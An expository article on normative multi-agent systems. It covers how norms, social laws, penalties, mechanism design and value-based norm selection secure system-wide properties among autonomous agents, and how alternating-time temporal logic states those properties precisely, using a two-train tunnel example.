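# Normative multi-agent systems and global properties: how system-wide goals are specified, checked and enforced among independent agents

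## What is a normative multi-agent system, and what are its global properties?

A normative multi-agent system is a group of autonomous agents together with explicit norms, which are obligations, prohibitions and permissions that the agents can follow or break. The idea developed in computer science in the early 1990s and has since attracted logicians, legal theorists and sociologists. Their shared problem is how to get independent programs, robots or people to behave well as a group without taking over each one's decisions.

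Road traffic is an everyday example. Each driver has a destination, and nobody controls all the cars. Yet the traffic as a whole should meet certain goals: cars should not collide, junctions should not lock up, and people should arrive in reasonable time. Traffic rules more or less achieve this by requiring each driver to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. Drivers can still run red lights, but most don't, and the roads work tolerably well despite those who do.

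### Agents, utilities and norms

An *agent* is a program, robot or person that chooses its own actions in pursuit of its own goals. A common definition for software agents, from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, is a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives. Here, *autonomy* means that the agent operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, point out that this notion of autonomy is non-social. In a system with norms, autonomy must also include the choice of whether to obey them. A program that executes every rule it receives has no such choice, so those rules function as ordinary program instructions.

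In a *multi-agent system*, several agents share an environment, and one agent's actions affect how well another succeeds. Moses and Tennenholtz, in *Artificial Social Systems*, give the example of an automated warehouse where fifty robots fetch and store products for tens of customers at a time. The robots may be serving different customers, so they have no common goal that would give them a reason to stay out of each other's way. Similarly, each branch of a trucking company may schedule its own drivers, but the branches' schedules together determine whether the company can meet later demand.

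*Utility* measures how good an outcome is for a particular agent. It may stand for money, or for something internal such as the energy a robot has left. Game theorists call an agent rational if it picks the actions that bring it the highest utility. Suppose two drivers meet on a road without markings, and each gets a utility of 1 if both keep to the same side and −1 if they don't. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) study this coordination game in *On the emergence of social conventions*. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are each a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver gains by switching alone. The drivers have a reason to agree on a side but no reason to prefer either one, and a rule of the road determines which side they use.

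Boella and colleagues use the word *norm* in the dictionary sense of "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group", not in the sense of an average or typical pattern. In an artificial system, a norm is an explicit rule about what agents must, must not or may do in given circumstances, and agents must be able to break it. This condition separates norms from physical limits, and engineers therefore call norms soft constraints rather than hard ones. For example, it makes no sense to forbid someone to be both in a room and not in it, because nobody could break the prohibition. The norms in force, together with the rules for applying and changing them, make up the *normative system*.

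### The founding idea

Research on multi-agent systems aims first to build autonomous agents. In the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), Tina Balke and six co-authors wrote that it is also important for such systems to "exhibit global desirable properties". They present norms, which human societies use for the same purpose, as one of several possible strategies for securing these properties, but they do not claim that norms will succeed.

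A *global property* is a condition on the states or histories of the whole system, which holds or fails regardless of what any single agent prefers. An example is "No two robots are ever in the same place", which can't be checked by inspecting only one robot. This property must hold at every moment. Other global properties require that something eventually happen, such as every robot reaching its destination, or set a level for some quantity, such as the number of cars that get through a junction in an hour. Baumfalk (2015), in a thesis on autonomous vehicles, describes the typical conflict between the vehicles' private goals and the traffic system designers' goal of safe roads or high throughput. A traffic control system uses norms and fines to align the vehicles' behaviour with the designers' goal.

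Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied a case small enough for proofs. Robots move one step at a time on a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, towards destinations that they receive at random moments. Two robots collide if they are on the same point. If the robots cannot sense each other, a traffic law can still prevent collisions by requiring them all to keep moving around a single snake-like loop that passes through every point of the grid. The robots advance in step, so none catches up with another, and each reaches any goal within a number of steps proportional to *n*², the length of the loop.

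Both global properties therefore hold, but the law can force robots to take long routes. On a ten-by-ten grid, a robot whose target lies one place behind it on the loop must make 99 moves to get there, and it has no choice of route. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore designed a second law for robots that can perceive others one step away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the fine one and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. The robots can then plan near-optimal routes, still without collisions. Both guarantees hold only if every programmer abides by the law. A designer also rarely wants just one property, since forbidding all motion would prevent collisions but also stop robots from reaching their targets.

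### The micro-macro question

Sociologists call the relation between what individuals do and what their society is like the micro-macro link. Boella and colleagues turn it into a design question for multi-agent systems, asking how to ensure system-level efficiency "whilst respecting individual autonomy". They take three possible answers from Verhagen's 2000 doctoral thesis.

Central control is the most obvious of these. One programmer writes the behaviour of every agent, or one controller directs them all. Boella and colleagues object that this seriously threatens the agents' autonomy, but the objections from the early 1990s were mostly practical. Moses and Tennenholtz observed that the communication, synchronisation and processing required grow dramatically with the number of agents and tasks, and that the whole system depends on one central element and its communication lines. Shoham and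 Tennenholtz were considering a plan for a Stanford building where members of the department would individually program a hundred or so mobile robots, much as they used their workstations. No single person would control all the robots, and nobody would want to reprogram them all whenever one joined or left.

Under internalised control, each agent's own program contains the restrictions. The standard example is social laws, which forbid certain actions in certain states to secure some objective. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without an arbiter or negotiation. Without restrictions, an arbiter may receive more requests than it can handle, or the agents may have to negotiate at every step.

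Structural coordination leaves choices to the agents and shapes the relations among them, so that their interactions produce the result. Boella and colleagues credit the idea to Sascha Ossowski and include under it systems whose agents learn norms. An earlier version of their introduction, in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), lists such learning separately, as a fourth answer. A 1997 paper by Shoham and Tennenholtz describes one way this learning could work. Agents meet at random, and each adopts the strategy that has earned it the most in total so far. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, for a class of games, a population following this rule eventually settles, without a legislator, on a convention that is rational for its members to accept.

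The three answers are more closely related than the list suggests. In the 1995 paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz treat complete central programming and complete freedom as two ends of one scale, with a social law that dictates every action at one end and a law with no content at the other. In the snake-like loop, control is internalised and there is no dispatcher, but the robots have as little choice as a dispatcher would leave them. Even when the rules are inside the agents, the agents' autonomy depends on how much the rules leave open.

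Moses and Tennenholtz called the search for a good setting on this scale the *golden mean problem*. A restriction removes some of an agent's own options, which may put goals out of reach, but it also removes options from everyone else, which may bring goals within reach. For example, if nothing forbids a car waiting at an intersection from pulling out at any moment, no other driver has a plan that guarantees a safe crossing. Agents' plans clash when the rules are too lax, and agents run out of useful things to do when the rules are too strict. There may be no single best compromise, and what counts as a good one depends on the application.

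### How the field formed

The idea is thus much older than the name. Shoham and Tennenholtz did not claim it as new even in their 1995 paper, which reached the journal in January 1992. They found it implicit in many places in artificial intelligence and credited Moses and Tennenholtz with making it explicit. In 1991, John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa had founded a series of workshops on the use of deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, in computer science. They wanted to use it because specifications of computer systems usually only ruled out illegal behaviour, without covering what should happen when it occurred anyway.

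The two lines of work came together in April 2005 at the University of Hertfordshire, where Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen organised the first symposium on normative multi-agent systems as part of a convention of the British society for artificial intelligence. The papers at the two-day symposium ranged from electronic marketplaces to the role of emotion in conformity. A second workshop followed in 2007 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for week-long computer-science seminars. The third was held in Luxembourg in July 2008, alongside the deontic logic conference, and the fourth at Dagstuhl in March 2009. The group returned to Dagstuhl in March 2012 for a seminar. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2012), who reported on it, had planned it around writing a standard reference for the field. Some forty specialists were invited, and their discussion groups drafted the seven chapters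 of the 2013 volume.

The workshops also produced ten guidelines for people who use norms in computer systems, drawn up by Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2009) in *Normative Systems in Computer Science*. Six come from the computer-science literature and four from philosophy. They include explaining why the norms in a system are soft constraints and how the norms can change while the system runs. Rotolo and van der Torre's 2011 survey, published nearly twenty years after the first traffic laws for robots, discusses guidelines by Boella and colleagues and then takes up two narrower questions, compliance and norm change.

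### Three definitions

Researchers did not agree on one definition of a normative multi-agent system in twenty years of work. Balke and her co-authors discuss three definitions, and doubt that complete consensus on what a norm is can be reached, because so many disciplines use the word.

Their *social definition*, which draws on the social sciences, describes a multi-agent system governed by restrictions on the agents' patterns of behaviour. The agents pass these restrictions on, actively or passively, and the restrictions have a social function and impact. The definition emphasises what norms do in a group and how they spread. It covers both norms that a designer sets beforehand and norms that emerge among the agents. In traffic, for example, an authority sets speed limits, while the custom of letting a car merge when traffic is slow grows out of what drivers expect of each other. The definition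 adds that norms should be contextual (driving rules apply only in traffic), prescriptive (those who know a rule also know that they may have to answer for breaking it) and followable (agents can physically both do and not do what the norm concerns).

The *norm-change definition* emerged from the 2005 symposium. In the wording of Boella and two colleagues, the agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms", while the normative systems specify how, and how far, the agents can modify those norms. This definition puts the agents' power over the norms first. Andrew Jones and José Carmo had earlier defined a normative system as a set of agents whose interactions are governed by norms that can be violated. Boella and colleagues arrived at their definition by rejecting this one, arguing that a normative system does not contain the agents themselves and that the older wording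 gave the agents no control over the set of norms.

The *mechanism-design definition* came from four days of discussion at the 2007 workshop. It defines a normative multi-agent system as a multi-agent system organised by mechanisms to "represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify, and enforce norms", to deliberate about norms, and to detect when agents violate or fulfil them. An open system, for example, needs a mechanism to communicate norms because newcomers may not know them.

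Whether a system counts as a normative multi-agent system depends on the definition. The robots on the grid, which come from the work that started the field, fail two of the three definitions. They plausibly meet the social definition, because a designer has restricted their behaviour for the benefit of all and a robot could physically drive the wrong way. They do not meet the norm-change definition, because they neither decide whether to obey the law nor have any say over it. They do not meet the mechanism-design definition either, because nothing in the system detects violations or enforces the law.

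None of the three requires any particular global property to hold. Desirable properties are the purpose of a normative multi-agent system, not part of its definition. A system of robots can have explicit norms, free agents and elaborate enforcement, and the robots may still collide. Whether given norms secure a given property has to be proved or tested case by case.

Between the 2005 and 2007 definitions, the field's interests also shifted, from what *Ten Challenges for Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) calls a legal view to an interactionist one. On the legal view, a fixed authority issues norms to regulate an open system, and agents mostly keep to them for fear of sanctions. On the interactionist view, which Cristiano Castelfranchi had promoted, norms emerge among the agents themselves. Agents conform because their goals happen to coincide, because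 they feel part of a group or because they share its values, and blame or exclusion often replaces formal punishment. Balke and her co-authors later warned against treating the two views as strict opposites, since norms may also emerge within legal systems. When the workshop participants voted on scenarios for the next generation of systems, more than half the votes went to social settings such as virtual communities and the online world Second Life, and fewer than a fifth to electronic commerce under centralised institutions. The 2008 paper's example is the online game EverQuest, where some 170 to 180 players from rival guilds formed a coalition that nobody had designed and cooperated for about three hours to kill a monster that the game's owner, Sony, had meant to be unkillable. The example complicates the phrase "global desirable properties", because the players and Sony disagreed about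 which outcome was desirable.

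## Why are the agents' utilities not enough, and who sets the system's goals?

Disagreements like the one between Sony and the EverQuest players are easier to analyse with a numerical example. Suppose three users share a store of 12 units. They visit it one at a time, in no fixed order, and draw one unit or none on each visit. Each unit is worth 2 to the user who draws it, and units left in the store are worth nothing to any of them. The global property is that the store never falls below 4 units.

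### Utility, welfare, equilibrium and global property

Each user would like to draw all 12 units, for a utility of 24. The sum of the three users' utilities, which economists call utilitarian *welfare*, is twice the number of units drawn, whoever draws them. It peaks at 24, when the store is empty. Self-interested play also empties the store, because any user gains 2 by taking a remaining unit. The global property lets the users draw only 8 units in total, which caps welfare at 16.

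In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, so their welfare is itself a reason to change the outcome. At the store, by contrast, self-interest already produces the highest possible welfare, and a planner who cared only about the sum of utilities would also empty the store. Any reason to keep a reserve, such as a fire next month or users who have not arrived yet, must therefore come from outside the users' utilities.

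Sometimes the agents' utilities do not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023) describes two robots on a grid three squares wide and two deep. Each robot shuttles between two diagonally opposite corners. Every move costs it 1 and every arrival earns it 3, so on the shortest route, which takes two moves, it averages ½ per move. That route always passes through one of the two middle squares. If the robots use different middle squares, they never meet. If they use the same one, they can repeatedly end up in it at the same moment. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, and each robot averages ½ in both, so no function of the two payoffs can distinguish the safe pattern from the dangerous one. Global properties need not concern the agents' interests, though some do,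 such as Shoham and Tennenholtz's requirement that every agent be able to reach its goals.

An agent can take account of norms and utilities without mixing them. In Odelstad and Boman's *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (2003), an agent picks the act with the best outcome among those that the norms permit. Their example is a team of robots collecting nuclear waste, where each robot's utility depends on how much it collects per unit of time. Each robot has a protected zone of nine squares around it, and the norms limit how far two zones may overlap. A robot may never move so that its zone coincides with another's, however much waste lies there. Similarly, a norm against drawing from the store when the reserve stands at 4 would let each user take a unit on every visit until the reserve reached that level.

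### Is the property only another utility term?

An economist may object that the separation is unnecessary, because if the reserve matters, someone should put a value on it and add it to the sum. Suppose every unit missing from the reserve carries a penalty *p*. When the users draw *d* units, the total becomes 2*d* − *p* · max(0, *d* − 8). Each of the first 8 units adds 2, and each further unit adds 2 − *p*.

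| Units drawn | Reserve left | Total utility | Total with *p* = 1 | Total with *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| 12 | 0 | 24 | 20 | 12 |

The penalty protects the reserve only if it exceeds 2. Below that, emptying the store still gives the best total, and at exactly 2 every amount from 8 to 12 is equally good. The threshold also depends on how the penalty is shared. If the three users split every penalty equally, a user who takes a unit gains 2 and bears only a third of *p*, so *p* must exceed 6 for self-interest to protect the reserve.

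Engineers make this substitution by accident. *OptArgus* (2026), which covers mistakes in optimisation models written by language models, lists it as "softening a hard constraint". Its example is a chemical tank whose stock must never fall below a safety level. If the model replaces that limit with a penalty for each missing unit, and the penalty is too small, the cheapest production plan lets the stock fall below the safety level.

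A penalty sometimes gives the same result as a requirement. At the store, any penalty above 2 does so, provided that a unit is never worth more than 2 to anyone and the penalty is always charged. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) examines a related substitution that is common in training neural networks. The engineer adds the whole restricted quantity to the objective with a fixed weight, instead of penalizing only the excess over the limit. In convex problems, where the objective's curve has no dips apart from the lowest one, the solution of the original problem also solves the weighted one if the weight is right.

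Without convexity, there may be no such weight. One of their examples is to minimise cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit ε that is smaller than 1. The answer is the point where sin *x* equals ε. Replacing the limit with a weight *c* means minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x* instead. For every *c* below 1, the minimum is at *x* = π/2, which breaks the limit. For every *c* above 1, it is at *x* = 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos *x*. At *c* = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no weight produces the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to violations, such as the one at the store.

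Even a penalty that works, such as "each missing unit costs 3", contains no commitment to any level. The requirement "the reserve never falls below 4" is true or false of any given history, so people can check it and hold someone to it. As Ramirez and colleagues point out about fixed weights, lowering a coefficient relaxes a requirement just as raising the limit would, but it can look like routine tuning.

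Setting the right penalty also requires knowing what the agents want. If a unit suddenly becomes worth 5 to one user, a penalty of 3 won't stop that user from taking the reserve. That may be the intended result if the reserve is there for urgent needs, and then a penalty is better than a strict requirement. Otherwise the penalty must exceed the most that any agent could gain from a violation, and a penalty that high is in effect a strict requirement. The economist is right that one can usually write a property as a large enough term in somebody's utility function. But that function would belong to someone who cares about the reserve, and none of the store's three users does.

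### How this differs from mechanism design

*Mechanism design* is the branch of game theory that designs rules for self-interested players. The desired outcome usually depends on the players' preferences. For example, an auctioneer may want a painting to go to whoever values it most. Only the bidders know how much they value it, so the rules must give them a reason to reveal this. A mechanism designer could ask which users should get the store's 8 available units, but 4 units must stay behind regardless of who gets the 8.

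A designer can still use the methods of mechanism design to achieve a global property. In what Gutierrez and colleagues call *equilibrium design*, a designer with a limited budget attaches rewards to particular agents in particular states, so that the equilibria of the resulting game have a given property. The property is the designer's goal, and the agents care only about their average payoffs.

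### From desires to norms

We have not yet explained where the reserve of 4 comes from. In *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2006) list four possible origins of norms, each with a drawback. A programmer can fix the norms in advance, but this works poorly in open systems. One agent can act as legislator, but is then vulnerable to attack and fraud. Conventions can emerge by themselves, but they take a long time and are hard to change. The agents can also negotiate the norms, but they need a fair and efficient protocol. Boella and van der Torre develop negotiation into the *social delegation cycle*, which begins with the agents' desires and ends with a check that the norm fulfils them.

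The agents, or their representatives, first negotiate a social goal. They take turns, and on its turn an agent either makes a proposal, which the others accept or reject, or breaks off the talks. A proposal must merge the agents' desires and meet certain conditions, several of them from social choice theory. The merged goal must be consistent, and it must include all the desires if they are compatible. When it merges the desires of two agents, it may not give full preference to one of them.

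The agents then negotiate a norm that would achieve the goal. The norm consists of obligations, together with sanctions or rewards. All the agents must be able to meet all their obligations, old and new, at the same time, and doing so must achieve the social goal. The sanctions must be things the agents want to avoid, and the rewards things they want.

Finally, each agent decides whether to accept the norm. It accepts only if the norm fulfils one of the agent's own desires that would otherwise go unfulfilled, and if every other agent's best decision is to comply, given that the rest comply.

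Boella and van der Torre illustrate the cycle with five tasks. Agent 1 can perform tasks 1 to 3, agent 2 can perform tasks 2 to 4, and agent 3 can perform tasks 3 to 5. Each agent wants the others to do the tasks it cannot do, and has a weaker desire not to work. The agents agree on the goal of completing all five tasks. Agent 1 proposes to do task 1 and leave task 2 to agent 2 and the other three to agent 3. Agent 2 accepts, but agent 3 refuses. Agent 2 then offers to do task 3 as well, and the others accept. In larger groups, where a task needs most but not all of the agents capable of it, an agent could stay idle and still benefit, so the norm includes a sanction for idleness. Some norms, such as the rule of the road, need no sanction.

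The cycle cannot produce every goal. At the store no user desires a reserve, so none would accept a norm whose only point was to hold 4 units back. But the users might want a guaranteed share, and Boella and van der Torre cover this case with a simpler version of the cycle, built from definitions by Tennenholtz. In this version, the social goal is a payoff that each agent can secure for itself, whatever the others do within the rules. Without a norm a user can secure nothing, since the other two may empty the store before it arrives. A quota of two units each secures a utility of 4 for everyone. It also leaves 6 units in the store, so the users would protect the reserve even though none of them wanted one. A norm is *quasi-stable* if no agent gains by breaking it while the others keep it. The quota is not yet quasi-stable, because a user who takes a third unit gains 2 in utility, so the users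 would have to add a sanction.

Boella and van der Torre say which goals and norms the agents may propose, but give no procedure for finding good ones. They also assume that violations automatically lead to sanctions, but real systems need a way to apply them.

### Weighing objectives against costs

Often several norms would achieve the same goal, or a designer has several goals that compete. *Optimal Social Laws* (Ågotnes and Wooldridge, 2010) treats the choice as an optimisation problem. The reasons, given in Ågotnes's later lectures, *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (2012), are that social laws have implementation costs and that a designer may have several objectives with different priorities. The designer therefore gives each objective a weight and looks for the *behavioural constraint*, a list of the actions forbidden in each state, with the highest score. The score is the total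 weight of the objectives that hold when the agents obey the constraint, minus the cost of its prohibitions.

Suppose the designer of the store gives the reserve a weight of 10, and each prohibition imposes a loss of 2 on the user concerned. To protect the reserve, the designer must forbid each of the three users to draw when the store stands at 4. The total loss is 6, which leaves a net gain of 4. If each prohibition imposed a loss of 4 instead, the total of 12 would exceed the weight, and the best choice would be to forbid nothing and let the store run dry. With these weights, the reserve can again be traded off against the users' losses, this time in the designer's own calculation. A designer who considers the reserve non-negotiable has to require it first and compare losses only among the constraints that secure it.

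The users may also have a reason to lie. Only they know what a prohibition costs them, and a user who expects compensation will be tempted to exaggerate. Wu, Huang and Wang note that Bulling and Dastani's norm-based mechanism design avoids this problem by assuming that everyone's preferences are public. In their own paper, *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), the designer buys the prohibitions at an auction. Each agent reports its cost per prohibition, and the designer chooses a constraint and pays the agents by rules announced beforehand. Wu and colleagues proved that honest reporting is every agent's best strategy, that no honest agent can expect to lose by taking part, and that no other mechanism with these properties gives the designer a higher expected profit.

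To get this result, the designer must count each reported cost *x* as *x* + *F*(*x*)/*f*(*x*), where *f* is the probability density of the agent's possible costs and *F*(*x*) is the probability that its cost is at most *x*. The extra amount reflects what the designer must pay agents to reveal what they know. If all costs between zero and some maximum are equally likely, the formula doubles the reported cost. At the store, three prohibitions that cost 2 each would count as 12. A profit-maximising designer would then give up a reserve worth 10, although protecting it would cost the users only 6.

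Wu and colleagues assume that every prohibition places the same burden on a given agent. They do so partly because agents may find it hard to estimate the burden of each prohibition separately, and partly because the assumption favours laws that forbid as little as possible. But counting prohibitions can mislead. For example, stopping the users at a reserve of 6 instead of 4 still takes three prohibitions, but reduces the users' utility by another 4.

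### Choosing norms by moral values

An authority may also prefer one norm to another because of the values behind it. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, turn this preference into a *linear program*, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are sums of weighted variables. Their example is airport border control, with five candidate norms. One permits all passengers to cross the border without further steps. Another obliges them all to register their passports. The other three require a form from all passengers, from locals only and from visitors only, respectively.

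The authority may not adopt norms that conflict or overlap. Free crossing conflicts with registering passports and with requiring a form for everyone. Registration and the form for everyone overlap because they do the same job, and the form for everyone also covers the separate forms for locals and visitors. Each norm *i* has a variable *x*ᵢ, which is 1 if the authority adopts the norm and 0 otherwise. A conflict between norms *i* and *j* is written as the inequality *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1.

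The method turns the values into numbers using the society's ranking, which in this case puts free movement above safety. The lowest value counts 1, and each higher value counts 1 more than the sum of all the values below it, so a longer ranking would give 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A norm's score is the sum of the values it supports, and the score of a set of norms is the sum of their scores. The authority can add weighted terms for the cost of the norms and for how many of the candidates the chosen set represents, and it can impose a budget. In one run with a budget of 5, the program selected free crossing, which cost nothing. When Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues raised its cost to 6, to reflect political trouble with neighbouring countries, the program selected passport registration.

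With values as the only criterion, the program has two equally good solutions, each scoring 3: free crossing plus a form for locals, and free crossing plus a form for visitors. Both are odd. Free crossing conflicts with a form for everyone because passengers cannot both fill in a form and simply walk through. The same reasoning applies to a form for visitors, but the model doesn't include that conflict. If it did, free crossing alone would score 2, the same as passport registration plus a form for visitors, despite the society's clear preference for free movement. With a third compatible safety norm on the list, safety would win. A single free movement norm counts for more than a single safety norm, but several safety norms can outweigh it, so the result depends on how finely someone has divided the candidate norms.

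Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also treat the values each norm supports as given. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a 2023 position paper by Montes, Osman and colleagues, determines them from the norm's effects. Human designers translate each value into a permanent goal, which the system can satisfy to varying degrees. When an agent considers a proposed norm, it models the interaction under that norm as a game, predicts how the others will play, and rates the predicted outcome against its goals. This is closer to a global property, since a norm that sounds safe but leads to accidents would score badly on safety. Montes, Osman and colleagues leave the mathematics to future work.

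Two recent papers, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), are about inferring a society's values from preferences instead of having a designer write them down. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) is about agreement between parties whose value systems differ.

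### Desirable to whom?

A sceptic may say that a "desirable" global property is just what the system's owner wants. The definition of a global property does not rule this out. For example, "no user ever leaves the platform" is a condition on the whole system, and a designer could look for norms that ensure it. In the auction for prohibitions, the designer openly maximises its own profit.

Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum, whose 1998 account of norm acceptance Boella and van der Torre draw on, would reply that agents need not recognise such a rule as a norm. On their account, an agent rejects a prescription as a norm if it believes that the issuer is serving only a private interest. This is a modest safeguard, because the agent does not have to know what the rule is good for. Badly informed agents can therefore accept a self-serving rule if they don't realise that it benefits only the issuer.

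Another reply is to let the agents make the norms. Montes, Osman and colleagues propose this for software agents, citing the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities that depend on a shared resource are much more likely to use it sustainably if they may make and enforce their own rules. Montes and colleagues concede that the negotiated norms may favour some agents, depending on the procedure and each agent's power, and that a very diverse society may not agree on any norms. In their proposal, humans keep control over what the values mean.

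A designer can also take the agents' interests into account without giving them a say. The auction compensates agents for the actions they give up. Gutierrez and colleagues study a benevolent designer who considers both the desired property and the players' welfare, measured in either utilitarian or egalitarian terms.

These replies protect the agents inside the system but do little for future users who may need the 4 units in the store. Those users take no part in the negotiation and have no costs to report at the auction, so unless the present users happen to care about them, somebody else has to set the goal on their behalf. A goal is therefore not illegitimate just because it comes from outside the agents' desires.

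## How is a global property written down precisely?

Whoever sets the goal must state it precisely enough for others to check it. "The trains should share the tunnel safely" leaves open whether two trains that never move are sharing it, and whether one may keep the other waiting forever. *Social Laws in Alternating Time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) removes such ambiguity by describing the system as a mathematical structure and the goal as a formula that is either true or false of it. The framework is still in use, and the paper's example of two trains and a tunnel is small enough to work out by hand.

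### States, actions and transitions

Two trains run round a circuit, one eastwards and the other westwards. Each has its own track except in a narrow tunnel, where the two tracks merge into one. A train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it, or in it. At each step it can *idle* or *move*. Moving takes it from away to waiting, from waiting into the tunnel, and from the tunnel back to away.

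A *state* describes the whole system at one moment. Here it consists of the positions of both trains, so there are nine states. All agents choose their actions at the same time, and the combination of their choices is a *joint action*. A *transition* leads from one state to the next under a joint action. The table lists every transition in the example, from Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*.

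| State | Eastbound | Westbound | Both idle | Only westbound moves | Only eastbound moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | away | away | q0 | q1 | q3 | q5 |
| q1 | away | waiting | q1 | q2 | q5 | q6 |
| q2 | away | in | q2 | q0 | q6 | q3 |
| q3 | waiting | away | q3 | q5 | q4 | q7 |
| q4 | in | away | q4 | q7 | q0 | q1 |
| q5 | waiting | waiting | q5 | q6 | q7 | q8 |
| q6 | waiting | in | q6 | q3 | q8 | q4 |
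| q7 | in | waiting | q7 | q8 | q1 | q2 |
| q8 | in | in | q8 | – | – | – |

The trains start in q0. In q8 they have crashed and can only idle. They can reach q8 from q5 if both move, from q6 if the eastbound train enters while the westbound one idles inside, and from q7 if the westbound train enters while the eastbound one idles inside. If both move in q6, they don't crash, because one train leaves as the other enters.

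In general, the model has a finite set of states *Q* with an initial state, a set of agents *Ag*, and a set of actions for each agent. A function ρ gives the states in which an agent can perform each action. A function τ gives the next state for each state and joint action. A function π lists the basic statements that are true in each state, such as in_E, short for "the eastbound train is in the tunnel". Van der Hoek and colleagues call this structure an action-based alternating transition system. Many later papers use a similar structure called a concurrent game structure.

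A *history* is an infinite sequence of states that follows the transitions. A *strategy* for an agent assigns one of its available actions to every state. If both trains fix a strategy, only one history can follow, but if only the eastbound train fixes one, many histories remain possible, depending on what the westbound train does.

### Reading formulas aloud

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which dates from 1997, is a language for describing such structures. Its symbols for time are ○ ("at the next step"), □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and U ("until"). A group of agents in double angle brackets goes before each of these, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "the agents in A can ensure that". In an example from slides by van der Hoek and colleagues, which uses Michael Wooldridge's initials, ⟨⟨mjw⟩⟩◇bored-audience means that mjw "has a strategy for ensuring that the audience is eventually bored".

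The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇p is true in a state if the members of A have strategies such that p becomes true at some point on every history that starts there and follows those strategies. The computer scientist François Laroussinie explains that older temporal logics cannot easily express this because the group must have some choice that works against every choice the others make. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, compares ATL with the older logics. Linear-time logic implicitly covers all paths a system can take, and branching-time logic can refer to all paths or to some path. ATL can pick out the paths that are possible outcomes of a game.

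Branching-time logic is the part of ATL that uses only the empty group and the group of all agents. The empty group controls no choices, so ⟨⟨⟩⟩□p means that p always holds whatever anyone does. The group of all agents controls every choice, so ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩◇p means only that p comes true on some possible history.

Here are five formulas about the trains, evaluated in q0 with no rules in force. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

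| Formula | Reading | In q0 |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨⟩⟩□¬(in_E ∧ in_W) | Whatever the trains do, they never crash. | false |
| ⟨⟨E⟩⟩□¬(in_E ∧ in_W) | The eastbound train can ensure that they never crash. | true |
| ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇in_E | The eastbound train can ensure that it eventually enters the tunnel. | true |
| ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇(in_E ∧ ¬in_W) | The eastbound train can ensure that it eventually has the tunnel to itself. | false |
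| ⟨⟨E, W⟩⟩◇(in_E ∧ ¬in_W) | The two trains together can ensure this. | true |

The first formula is false because the trains can move together twice and crash. The second is true because the eastbound train can stay out of the tunnel for ever. The third is true because the eastbound train can enter the tunnel whenever it chooses, though it may crash. But it cannot guarantee that it will have the tunnel to itself. If it never leaves q0, it never enters. If it does leave, the westbound train may move too, and then both are waiting in q5. If the eastbound train idles there, the westbound train may idle too, and both could wait for ever. If the eastbound train moves, the westbound train may also move, and they crash. If the westbound train cooperates, the eastbound train can enter the tunnel alone.

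These strategies assume that each train can see the whole state. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, study an extension of ATL for agents that cannot. Such an agent must choose the same action in any two states it cannot tell apart. A waiting eastbound train that cannot see whether the tunnel is occupied cannot distinguish q3 from q6. Moving is safe in q3 but dangerous in q6, so the train cannot use a strategy that moves only in q3. Their example has two robots that share a heavy oxygen tank and have different sensors. The robots have no reliable one-step plan even after both can push in the right direction, because one of them does not know which direction that is.

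### Safety, liveness and powers

A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, as in ⟨⟨⟩⟩□¬(in_E ∧ in_W). A history that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, as in ⟨⟨⟩⟩◇in_E, "whatever the trains do, the eastbound one eventually enters the tunnel". No finite stretch of history can refute this, since the train might still enter later. Any property of single histories is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

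ATL also expresses what agents can bring about, which cannot be determined from a single history. Suppose an observer watches both trains stay idle in q0 forever. The drivers may be resting and able to leave at any time, or a rule may forbid them to move. The history is the same in both cases, but ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇waiting_E is true only in the first. Evaluating it requires knowing which transitions the train could have taken.

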